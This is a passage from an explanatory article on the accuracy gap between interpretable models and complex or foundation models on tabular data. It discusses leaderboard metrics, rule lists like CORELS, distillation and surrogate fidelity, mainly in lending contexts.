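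Both boards report a percentage called improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines for one dataset as

(*e* − *e*\*) / *e* × 100%,

where *e* is the method's error and *e*\* is the lowest error that any method on the board achieved. The board then averages this over datasets. A method with 20% improvability on a dataset would have to cut its error by a fifth to match the best.

The same improvability percentage can correspond to very different gaps in AUC, the measure a lender uses. For a yes-or-no task, the error is 1 minus the AUC. A method with 20% improvability therefore trails the best method by 0.25 points of AUC if the best scores 0.99 (the other scores 0.9875), but by 2.5 points if the best scores 0.90 (the other scores 0.875). On noisy tasks, even a sizeable gap in AUC gives a small percentage. On the Lending Club loans, logistic regression trailed the EBM by 0.9 points of AUC,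 an improvability of 2.7%.

These TabArena averages for October 2026 come from tables that Cheng and colleagues published. The three older methods are shown in their strongest form, in which TabArena's software tuned each method and averaged several versions of it. The linear figure for classification is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 numerical |
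|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (highest-rated foundation model) | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| LightGBM | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The EBM's performance is much closer to LightGBM's than to that of the foundation model, Kumo-Tabular. If the classification averages held on every dataset, the EBM's error would be about 3.5% higher than LightGBM's and about 21% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. A bank that replaced a LightGBM model with an AUC of 0.85 might then see its AUC fall to about 0.845, while replacing a foundation model with the same AUC might lower it to about 0.82. These AUC estimates are rough, because the gap varies between datasets and eight of the 38 tasks have more than two classes and use a different error measure.

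The EBM also compares well with the random forests that Breiman graded A+ for prediction. A tuned and averaged forest has an improvability of 22.7% over the 51 datasets, slightly worse than the EBM's 20.6%. The EBM's result doesn't depend much on tuning, since its improvability is 22.2% with default settings.

The interpretable model does less well on numerical outcomes. If the averages held everywhere, its error would be about 7% above LightGBM's and 19% above Kumo-Tabular's, and a linear model's error would be 62% above Kumo-Tabular's. An analyst who used a linear model as the only proxy would greatly overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

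BeyondArena has no EBM entry, so it can only show how linear models compare. On its 44 numerical datasets, the best linear entry had an improvability of 24.5%, against 7.9% for LightGBM and 3.5% for the leading foundation model. The 24.5% means an error about a third higher than the best method's. LightGBM avoids most of that excess error without pretraining, so linear models do worse on these data mainly because they can't represent curves and interactions. An EBM might have done much better, as it did on TabArena.

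The linear models' improvability for numerical outcomes is 24.5% on one board and 38.7% on the other. The boards use different datasets and a different set of competitors, so neither figure is a general estimate of what a linear model loses. Improvability also tends to overstate the gap to any one rival, because it compares each method with the best entry on each dataset, and nobody knows in advance which entry that will be. Even Kumo-Tabular falls 4.4% short of this standard. The standard also rises as stronger models join. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported 7.0% for its main model in September, and the October table lists the same model at 7.6%.

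The foundation models' lead may not carry over in full to a bank's data. In June 2026, *Beyond IID* found that the openly available ones did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but that boosted trees and other neural networks were still better on larger tables and on groups absent from training. Newer models led the full BeyondArena leaderboard by October, though some of their results were filled in with estimates. Cheng and colleagues trained their model on artificial tables, after filtering out any whose outcome was too hard to predict. They acknowledge that many real datasets are noisy in this way and that their model may do less well on them. Loan defaults are noisy, and noise also tends to narrow the gap between simple and complex models.

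### Why rankings do not show the size of a gap

Both leaderboards order their entries by Elo, a rating system from chess. Erickson and colleagues treat each dataset as a set of matches between methods, and the method with the lower error wins. The chance that method A beats method B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1.

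On TabArena in October, LightGBM had a rating of 1410 and the EBM had 1254. Under the rating formula, LightGBM should have the lower error about 71% of the time. The ratings don't depend on the margin of each win, so they would be the same whether LightGBM's AUC was higher by 0.0001 or by 0.1 in each of its wins. A bank therefore can't use them to find out what it would lose by switching to an EBM.

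Methods that win equally often can lose by different amounts. On BeyondArena, a tuned linear model and a random forest with default settings had almost the same rating, 873.7 and 873.3, but the linear model's average improvability was 30.1% and the forest's was 26.1%. The linear model must therefore have lost by larger margins.

Position in the table is even less informative. On TabArena the EBM came 58th of 99 entries and LightGBM came 25th, but only 3.5 percentage points of improvability separate them. Many of the entries between them are versions of the same few programs with different amounts of tuning. If someone submitted ten more versions of a program slightly better than the EBM, the EBM would drop ten places without predicting any worse.

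An overall rank can also hide differences between datasets. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculates the range of ranks that the evidence supports for each TabArena model, and finds two models with identical overall ranges but different patterns of success on individual datasets. *Position* (2026) separately analyses TabArena's 30 yes-or-no tasks, 8 tasks with several classes and 13 numerical tasks. A lender should look only at the yes-or-no tasks, preferably those with datasets similar to its own in size and noise.

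### Two scientific cases

Benchmark averages come from general-purpose methods. In two scientific fields, researchers built deep networks for a specific problem, and others later found that a very simple model performed as well.

In *Deep Learning of Aftershock Patterns Following Large Earthquakes*, DeVries and colleagues (2018) divided the rock around large earthquakes into small cells and trained a neural network to predict which cells would have aftershocks. Its inputs described how the earthquake had changed the stress in each cell. The network had 13,451 parameters and an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for a stress criterion that seismologists commonly used.

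Mignan and Broccardo (2019) responded in *One Neuron versus Deep Learning in Aftershock Prediction* with a logistic regression on two measured quantities, the distance from the fault and the fault's average slip, which reached an AUC of 0.85. The 27-point gap between the network and the stress criterion therefore reflected the criterion's weakness and was not evidence that the problem needed a deep network. The logistic regression succeeded with different inputs from the network's, so an analyst building a proxy need not use the complex model's inputs.

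The other problem, from genetics, is to predict how a cell's gene activity will change when biologists switch particular genes on or off. In *Deep-Learning-Based Gene Perturbation Effect Prediction Does Not Yet Outperform Simple Linear Baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep networks, five of them foundation models trained on single-cell data. One experiment used data on 100 genes activated one at a time and 124 pairs activated together. The models learned from the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

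The simple model added the two genes' separate effects. If activating gene A raises some measurement by 2 units and activating gene B raises it by 1, the prediction for both together is 3. None of the seven networks beat it, so their extra complexity brought no gain in accuracy on this test. The additive model can never predict that two genes will interact, and interactions are often what biologists are looking for. But the networks were no better at finding interactions than a baseline that predicted no change. The "not yet" in the title is fair, because later models may do better.

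### Where simple models fall far behind

The gap is wide on some tabular data. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares the macro F1 of logistic regression, a decision tree and XGBoost on seven public datasets. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's true members that the model finds. Macro F1, which has a maximum of 1, averages these scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

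| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | Gap to the better simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Bank customers leaving | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| High or low income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
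| Forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Phases of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

The task in the forest data (called CO in the paper) is to predict the type of tree cover on a patch of land from features such as its elevation and soil. Logistic regression gets about half of XGBoost's score. The decision tree closes most of the gap but still scores 10 points lower than XGBoost, and a tree that does this well on half a million rows may have far too many branches for anyone to read. On the credit data, logistic regression comes within 1.5 points of XGBoost.

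These datasets differ in several ways at once, so the table alone isn't enough to identify the cause, but together with the larger studies it supports a few explanations. One is the shape of the relation between inputs and outcome. Billa and colleagues measured how far each of their numerical datasets departed from a straight-line relation. Linear models did worse as the departure grew, while GAMs, trees and symbolic regression continued to perform well. When a single input was strongly correlated with the outcome, all the methods did about equally well.

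The car ratings show how much the gap can depend on the choice of interpretable model when inputs interact. The dataset's creators generated each rating from fixed rules about inputs such as price, safety and size. Under these rules, a low safety score makes a car unacceptable whatever its price. A tree can express that rule better than logistic regression, which adds up separate points for each input. The tree scores 0.932 and logistic regression scores 0.358, so an analyst who had tried only logistic regression would have put the gap at 62 points instead of 4.

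The gesture data are harder for both simple models. The task is to identify which phase of a gesture a speaker is in from the velocities and accelerations of their hands and wrists. As with pixels, one measurement is of little use without the others. No single input or short rule predicts the phase well, and even XGBoost reaches only 0.638. A low score for the complex model is therefore not a reliable sign that a simple one will match it.

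The number of rows matters too, because a complex model needs many cases to learn fine distinctions. XGBoost has 581 times as many rows to learn from in the forest data as in the credit data. Foundation models weaken the common advice that a simple model is the safe choice for a small dataset, because they have already learned from other tables. Erickson and colleagues found that they were strongest on TabArena's smaller datasets, even without tuning. A hospital with records for 1,000 patients now has to test a foundation model before concluding that no complex model would outperform logistic regression, even if it expects boosted trees to have too little data to do so.

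## Building a proxy strong enough to be a fair test

The measured performance gap between a complex model and its proxy depends on how well each was built. A poor proxy makes the complex model look necessary when a better simple model would have matched it. If the complex model is untuned, the proxy looks good enough only because it is being compared with a weak model.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare CART, a decision-tree program from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She also notes that tuning one algorithm can change its score more than switching to another. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method carefully and the baselines carelessly. This can understate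 the accuracy of either interpretable or complex models, depending on which kind the researcher is promoting.

### The candidates

Analysts working with tabular data can choose among several forms of interpretable model:

| Family | Form | What a reader can follow | What it represents badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear model | A weighted sum of a few inputs | How much each input adds | Curves and interactions |
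| Integer scoring system | The same, with small whole-number weights | The whole sum, by hand | Curves and interactions |
| Rule list | If … else if … else | The one rule that decided a case | Gradual trends |
| Decision tree | Branching questions | The path to one leaf | Gradual trends |
| GAM without pairs | A sum of one curve per input | Each curve separately | Interactions |
| GAM with pairs | The same, plus terms for two inputs at once | Each curve, and a heat map for each pair | Interactions of three or more inputs |

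*Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a scoring system for sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more if it is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point may need a proper test. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and an index of 32 gets 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 points. Without the high blood pressure she would have 0. A doctor can work out in her head how changing one factor changes the score, which would be hard with weights such as 53.2 and −61.8.

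Every scoring system is a linear model, and every linear model is a GAM. The best GAM therefore fits the training data at least as well as the best linear model, although it may do worse on new cases if there are few data. Rudin, Chen and colleagues recommend GAMs for continuous measurements such as age or blood pressure, and trees or rule lists for categories that interact in complicated ways. These are rules of thumb, so an analyst should still try several families. User studies are needed to find out how easily people can use each one.

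### A price for size

Any of these models can grow until nobody can read it. A common remedy is to charge a price λ for each unit of size, as in the earlier example of trees and noisy outcomes. The analyst then looks for the model that minimizes

error + λ × size,

where error is measured on the training cases and size is the number of rules in a list, leaves in a tree or inputs in a scoring system. At λ = 0.01, a further term must cut training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. With 10,000 training cases, that means 100 fewer mistakes.

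Setting the penalty per rule, λ, too high can create a false gap between the proxy and the complex model. Suppose a lender has a three-rule list, and five further rules would each reduce error by 0.8 percentage points. At λ = 0.01, a rule must reduce error by at least 1 point to be added, so the proxy leaves out all five and ends up 4 points less accurate than an eight-rule list that loan officers might have read without difficulty. The analyst should therefore fit the proxy at several values of λ, compare the results by cross-validation, and ask the intended users how long a list they can handle.

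### Why the search method matters

Penalizing size does not guarantee that a program will find the best model under that penalty. CART grows a tree greedily, choosing at each step the split that most improves the fit right away and never going back to change an earlier one.

An invented example shows how this can fail. A lender has 400 past borrowers. Half have a seasonal income and half a monthly one, and in each group half have seasonal repayments and half monthly. Borrowers default exactly when their repayment schedule doesn't match their income. The lender also knows about earlier delinquencies, which alone correctly predict whether a borrower defaults for 60% of borrowers in every group.

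Splitting first on income or the repayment schedule doesn't help predict default, because half the borrowers on each side of either split default. CART therefore splits first on delinquency, and a four-leaf tree that starts there can be right for at most 70% of borrowers. An optimized four-leaf tree splits first on income, then splits each side on the repayment schedule, and is right for every borrower.

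Rudin, Chen and colleagues show a similar failure on Monk 2, a small artificial benchmark dataset. CART's tree had 16 leaves and was 69.4% accurate on test cases. GOSDT, a program that minimizes error plus a penalty for each leaf, found a tree with 9 leaves and 73.2% accuracy. An analyst who tried only CART would have overstated any advantage of a complex model over trees by almost 4 percentage points. A greedy program like CART also doesn't measure how far its tree is from the best one, so if the tree does badly, the analyst can't tell whether trees are wrong for the data or the program missed a good one.

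Rounding can spoil a scoring system in much the same way. Suppose a logistic regression has weights of 5.3 and 6.1 for two inputs and 0.25 for each of twenty others. Rounding turns these into 5, 6 and twenty zeros. But for someone with all twenty of those characteristics, the small weights add up to 5, nearly as much as the first input's weight. RiskSLIM, a program by Ustun and Rudin, avoids this by searching directly for the best whole-number weights between −10 and 10.

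In 2021, the best tree optimizers took about ten minutes to handle a few thousand cases with some tens of yes-or-no inputs. Someone also has to split numerical inputs at thresholds beforehand (such as "age over 50"), and using too few thresholds can reduce accuracy. Optimization doesn't guarantee a better tree, either. Rudin mentions reports that one company's optimized trees often did no better than CART's.

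### How CORELS finds the best rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that finds the rule list with the lowest error plus λ × size and proves that no better one exists. Trying every list would take far too long. With 100 candidate conditions, there are about 970,000 ordered lists of three conditions and 9 billion of five. CORELS rules out most of them without examining them:

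1. A separate program supplies candidate conditions that each cover enough cases, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male".
2. CORELS starts with an empty list and extends it one condition at a time. For each condition, it predicts whichever outcome is more common among the cases that the condition catches.
3. For each unfinished list, it adds the error so far to the price of the rules so far. No extension can score lower than this total, because the first matching rule decides each case and later rules cannot undo its mistakes.
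4. If the total is no lower than the score of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list along with all its extensions.
5. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, it keeps only the better one.
6. When no unfinished lists remain, the best complete list is the optimal one.

For example, suppose λ = 0.01 and the best complete list so far has three rules and 32% error, for a score of 0.35. An unfinished list of two rules already misclassifies 34% of all cases. It can't score below 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36 however it continues, so CORELS discards it and the thousands of longer lists that begin the same way. CORELS can examine the lists in various orders, and *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that the order affects its speed but not the final score, given enough time and memory.

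Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions supplied, so a list that uses other conditions might be better, and another list might do better on new cases.

### Three rules against COMPAS

American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs, in decisions about bail and parole. Angelino and colleagues tested whether a short list could match it. They used records from Broward County, Florida, from the news organization ProPublica, which had also fitted its own linear model to the COMPAS scores. CORELS found this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

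- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences falls under the second rule, while a 30-year-old with the same record reaches the last line. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS and had similar true and false positive rates.

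A short list of inputs also makes clerical errors less likely. Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, counts 137 factors that someone must enter by hand for COMPAS. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 75% of the surveys contain at least one error. If the survey had only age, sex and prior offences, 3% would.

The result is weaker evidence against complexity than it appears. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin concedes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. COMPAS is secret rather than complex, so a list that matches it has not necessarily matched a complex model. Angelino and colleagues provide better evidence with their finding that their lists were also as accurate as random forests.

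The list had an advantage too, because CORELS learned from Broward County's own records and COMPAS did not. But the list gives only a yes or a no, whereas COMPAS gives a graded score that can separate slightly risky people from very risky ones. CORELS also treated a wrongly predicted arrest as being as bad as a missed one, and a court might disagree.

### The FICO credit challenge

FICO's 2018 contest is a closer test because the rival models were complex. The data cover about 10,000 credit applicants and 23 inputs. A two-layer additive model won one of the prizes. Its first layer has ten small models, each of which turns part of the credit record, such as past delinquencies, into a subscale. The second layer combines the ten subscales into a final risk estimate.

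Rudin and colleagues included it in their comparison of seven methods. These are six of them, with results averaged over ten test sets:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
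| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

In Rudin's own slides, the best complex model's accuracy is slightly higher, at 73%. Either way, the additive model leads by only about one point, which is less than the roughly two points by which each model's accuracy varied between test sets. The comparison therefore gives good reason to think that the additive model is not much worse, though little reason to think that it is better.

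Even that depends on how well the researchers tuned the complex models. The random forest scored 3.4 points below logistic regression, which may mean it needed more tuning. If the forest had been the only complex model in the comparison, complexity would have seemed to hurt performance. The table also contains no tabular foundation model, so a bank facing the same question today would have to run a new test.

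The applicants are also an unusual, high-risk group, with roughly equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters. Rudin and colleagues describe them this way and take success on such a difficult group as a good sign for other problems. But noise favours simple models, so the gap between simple and complex models could be wider among ordinary applicants.

Ten subscales and a combining step are harder to follow than a five-line scorecard. For readers who need something smaller, GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree with about 72% accuracy. Another program took 3.15 seconds to fit a GAM with 11 inputs and no pairwise interactions, which was 72.4% accurate in cross-validation.

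### Using the complex model as a teacher

An analyst who has a complex model can use it to build a better proxy. A direct proxy learns from outcomes, which are often noisy. If two borrowers have nearly identical records and only one defaults, the proxy has to fit a 1 and a 0. A surrogate learns from the complex model's predictions instead, which might be 0.4 for both borrowers because the model has averaged out some of the randomness. Researchers call this distillation, with the complex model as teacher and the simple one as student.

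For a GAM, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) sets out the calculation. The student's curves *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are those that minimize the average of

(*F*(*x*) − *h*₀ − *h*₁(*x*₁) − *h*₂(*x*₂) − …)²,

where *F*(*x*) is the teacher's output and *h*₀ is a constant. That paper uses the student to explain the teacher, but an analyst can also test the student against recorded outcomes as a possible replacement.

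Biehler, Guermazi and Starck (2022), in *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*, compared ordinary CART trees with trees trained with a neural network as teacher. On census data about income, the best method raised the F1 score by 2.3 points on average. On the board game Connect Four, accuracy rose by 2.7 points with a method that still used the recorded outcomes but gave more weight to cases that were easy for the teacher. On handwritten digits, a teacher made almost no difference.

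The largest gain came on the bank's own card transactions, of which only 0.07% were fraudulent. There the students beat ordinary trees by more than 10 points on a version of F1 that accounts for the money at stake, and they came close to the teacher. *Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation* (2019) reports a smaller gain for trees that predict how people choose to travel. The student was 73.3% accurate, compared with 72.3% for a tree trained on recorded choices.

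A teacher can also label cases that have no recorded outcome. Biehler and colleagues tried this with 3,866 labelled cases of a computer program's running times. When they added 11,838 cases that the teacher had labelled, the tree's squared error fell from 24.7 to 10.3. Doubling the number of added cases raised the error slightly, to 11.4. On BPCE's records of losses from defaulted accounts, the technique barely changed the squared error.

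These gains are large enough to make a surrogate worth trying, but no single method was best in every case. Some of the trees were also 12 levels deep, which allows up to 4,096 leaves, and a tree that large is not a usable proxy even if the teacher improves it.

### Using the complex model to find features

Another approach is to take only the useful inputs from the complex model and let the proxy learn from the recorded outcomes. Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019), in *SAFE ML*, do this in four steps:

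1. Train a complex model, such as XGBoost.
2. Set one input to each of its possible values in turn, for every case, and record the average prediction at each value. This gives a curve for that input.
3. Cut the input where the curve changes level. If the input is a set of categories, merge those with similar average predictions.
4. Train a simple model on the new inputs and the recorded outcomes.

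In one artificial dataset, the outcome depended on a numerical input whose effect jumped at two points and on a categorical input whose 40 values formed three groups. Plain logistic regression was 73.6% accurate and XGBoost was 96.0% accurate. SAFE cut the numerical input into three ranges and merged the 40 categories into three groups that nearly matched the true ones. Logistic regression on these new inputs was 97.6% accurate, so its original 22-point gap with XGBoost came entirely from how its inputs were encoded.

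Results on real data were weaker. On a diabetes dataset, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.1%, compared with 73.4% for XGBoost. On a blood-donor dataset, it fell from 74.9% to 66.8%. Gosiewska and colleagues acknowledge using a single split of each dataset and choosing the best of 25 settings by performance on the test data. That choice inflates the refined models' scores, so some of their wins over XGBoost may not be real.

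SAFE treats each input separately, so it cannot find interactions. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a foundation model to find them. Their method, TabDistill, fits TabPFN to the data and estimates, for each case, which groups of two or three inputs jointly affect the prediction. It then adds the few groups that appear most often to an EBM as extra terms.

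The TabDistill paper compared nine methods of choosing an EBM's pairwise interactions, including FAST, the usual one, and ranked them by the error of the resulting EBM. It used 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 inputs. For numerical outcomes, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.82 when the EBM could have only one interaction, and FAST had 3.56. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.23 and 4.91. TabDistill therefore helps most when the EBM has few interactions, which is what a readable proxy needs. On classification tasks judged by AUC, however, FAST ranked slightly better at five and six interactions.

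Jia and colleagues also ranked the EBM against complex models on one collection of numerical datasets. With four of TabDistill's interactions, it had an average rank of 2.26, between TabPFN at 1.63 and XGBoost at 3.30. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the datasets were small. Some of the chosen interactions are also harder to read than a pair. For used Fiat 500 prices, TabDistill found an interaction between longitude, latitude and model type, which takes a separate map for each model type. Any spurious interaction in the foundation model can also pass into the EBM.

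### When only the last step is readable

KernelICL is a harder candidate to classify. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, modified a foundation model called TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes,

*ŷ* = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *wₙyₙ*,

where *yᵢ* is 1 if past borrower *i* defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first defaulted, the applicant's predicted risk is 50%. A loan officer can pull all three files.

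The weights depend on how similar each past borrower is to the applicant. A neural network measures this similarity by turning every record into 512 numbers and comparing them. The loan officer can see which borrowers influenced the result, but not why the network treats them as similar to the applicant.

This readable last step lowers accuracy only slightly. On 55 yes-or-no datasets, the three versions of KernelICL averaged 82.8% to 82.9%, compared with 83.05% for a single run of TabICL and 83.3% for its usual ensemble. But two of these versions spread the weight so widely that a reader would have to inspect the equivalent of 29% of the training cases, or 2,900 files for a bank with 10,000 past loans. A version that uses only the five most similar cases is practical to inspect, but its accuracy drops to 81.3%.

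Miftachov and colleagues used a diabetes dataset to check whether the similarities make sense. The five-case version was right for 75.3% of 154 test patients, compared with 68.8% for a method that measures similarity directly on the inputs. The cases it chose were especially close to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors. This is somewhat reassuring about the network, but a doctor still cannot follow how it picked the cases.

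A useful test is whether the simple model still works after someone deletes the complex one. A distilled tree passes, as do SAFE's logistic regression and an EBM with interactions from TabDistill. KernelICL fails because it needs the network for every new applicant, so it is best classed as a complex model with a readable final step. Doctors who like to compare patients with earlier cases may find it useful, but a bank could not use it to tell an applicant which parts of her record counted against her.

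### Checks on effort, data and computing cost

Before trusting a gap, an analyst should check that both models were tuned properly. Ideally, each is tuned until its score on validation data (cases set aside for this purpose) stops improving. Trying the same number of settings for each is a reasonable start, but some models need more tuning than others. The proxy's settings include λ, the number of pair terms and the thresholds for numerical inputs. Neither model should be tuned on the test cases, or the gap will favour whichever model had more settings to choose from.

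Both models also need the same training cases and information. If the analyst adds a debt-to-income ratio for the proxy, the complex model should get it too. In Rudin's New York manhole project, being able to interpret the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. That is a good reason to build an interpretable model early, but the analyst has to retrain both models on the corrected data before comparing them.

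If the complex model serves as the teacher, the bank also needs to check whether it trained on the test cases. If it did, its predictions can pass their outcomes on to the student, and the test no longer measures performance on unseen cases. This can easily happen with a model in daily use, because its builders may have trained it on all the data they had. In that case, the bank has to train a fresh copy without the test cases and use it both as the teacher and as the model the student is compared against.

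Finding a good proxy can be slow. RiskSLIM may need an hour for a few thousand cases, but the bank spends that time only when it builds or updates the model. If an optimizer runs out of time, the analyst should report how much the score could still improve. For example, if the best rule list so far scores 0.35 and no unfinished list can score below 0.34, further searching could improve the score by at most 0.01.

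The time each prediction takes matters more in daily use. BPCE has a split second to accept or refuse an online card payment. A complex model that takes longer can't be used for this, so the analyst should compare the small tree with the best complex model that is fast enough.

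## Measuring performance and agreement on the same test cases

A proxy can perform as well as a complex model without making the same predictions, so an analyst needs to measure both the performance gap and fidelity. The performance gap is the main evidence for or against replacement. Fidelity matters most when a bank keeps the complex model and uses the proxy to explain it, because the proxy then has to reproduce the complex model's incorrect predictions as well as its correct ones.

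### Counting the cases

Suppose a bank uses a complex model and two proxies, A and B, to predict whether borrowers defaulted on 10,000 past loans that it did not use to build any of the three. The complex model is right in 8,500 cases, and each proxy is right in 8,440.

| | Complex model and proxy A | Complex model and proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,190 | 7,440 |
| Only the complex model right | 310 | 1,060 |
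| Only the proxy right | 250 | 1,000 |
| Both wrong | 1,250 | 500 |

With *n* test cases, the formulas are

accuracy of the complex model = (number of cases where *b*(*x*) = *y*) / *n*,

accuracy of the proxy = (number of cases where *g*(*x*) = *y*) / *n*,

fidelity = (number of cases where *g*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)) / *n*.

The complex model's accuracy is 85.0% and each proxy's is 84.4%, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. But the proxies differ in fidelity. When there are only two possible predictions, two models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Proxy A therefore agrees with the complex model on 8,190 + 1,250 = 9,440 cases, or 94.4%, and proxy B agrees on 7,940, or 79.4%.

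As an explanation, B incorrectly predicts the complex model's output for a fifth of the borrowers. As a replacement, B is as accurate as A, but switching to it would change the prediction for 2,060 borrowers, compared with 560 for A. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) points out that such changes can mean refusing people the lender would previously have approved, even if the new model is more accurate on average. A bank may therefore prefer A even if it plans to stop using the complex model.

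### What fidelity implies about accuracy

The counts show why high fidelity keeps the gap small. Write *c* for the number of cases where only the complex model is right and *p* for the number where only the proxy is right. Then

gap = (*c* − *p*) / *n* and disagreement = (*c* + *p*) / *n*.

Neither count can be negative, so the gap can never be larger than the disagreement, whichever model is ahead:

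|gap| ≤ 1 − fidelity.

For A, this limits the gap to 5.6 points. The inequality also holds with three or more classes, where two models can disagree while both are wrong. Such cases add to the disagreement but not to the gap.

Similar accuracy guarantees much less about fidelity. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two models' disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. In the example this limit is 15.0% + 15.6% = 30.6%, and B's disagreement is well within it. Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that two models with 90% and 91% accuracy may disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases.

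In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) found that a linear model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people in ProPublica's COMPAS records. They searched for the model that conflicted most, so an ordinary proxy would probably disagree less. But someone who looked only at accuracy could not tell whether they had picked such a model.

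Some agreement is also due to chance. If two models with accuracies *m* and *p* make their mistakes independently, they still agree on a share

*e* = *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)

of cases, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study comparing vision models with people, explains. For the complex model and either proxy, *e* is 74.1%. B's 79.4% is therefore only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − *e*) / (1 − *e*), puts this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.21. Kappa has limits of its own. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that it cannot be high for two models with very different accuracies, and that it is undefined if both are perfect. It is best to report it next to the accuracies.

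Rare outcomes can also make fidelity look high. If each model predicts default for 5% of applicants, the two agree on at least 90% of cases even if they never flag the same person. The bank should therefore also count how many of the complex model's predicted defaulters the proxy also flags. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites research that, for this reason, calculates fidelity separately for each class.

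### Numerical predictions and probabilities

For numerical predictions, the R² formula given earlier measures fidelity, because it compares the proxy with the complex model's outputs. To measure performance, the analyst compares the proxy with the recorded outcomes instead:

R² for performance = 1 − Σ(*g*(*x*) − *y*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *ȳ* is the average outcome.

A similar inequality holds for root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between two sets of numbers:

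|RMSE(*g*, *y*) − RMSE(*b*, *y*)| ≤ RMSE(*g*, *b*).

RMSE behaves like a distance, so the RMSEs between the outcomes, the complex model's predictions and the proxy's predictions are like the sides of a triangle. The lengths of two sides can't differ by more than the length of the third. Suppose a complex model predicts losses on defaulted loans with an RMSE of $1,000, and the proxy's predictions differ from the complex model's by an RMSE of $200. The proxy's own RMSE must then be between $800 and $1,200.

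A surrogate can have a high R² against a network and still predict the real outcome much less accurately. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear surrogate on the network's outputs. The surrogate's R² against the network was 0.92, so the RMSE between them was √0.08, or 28%, of the standard deviation of the network's outputs. Against the actual costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. Testing only the surrogate would therefore have suggested that replacing the network with a linear model lowers R² by 0.20, when the loss could be as small as 0.09. On Craven and Shavlik's heart disease data, the surrogate was better than the model trained directly on the outcomes, so neither type of proxy is reliably better.

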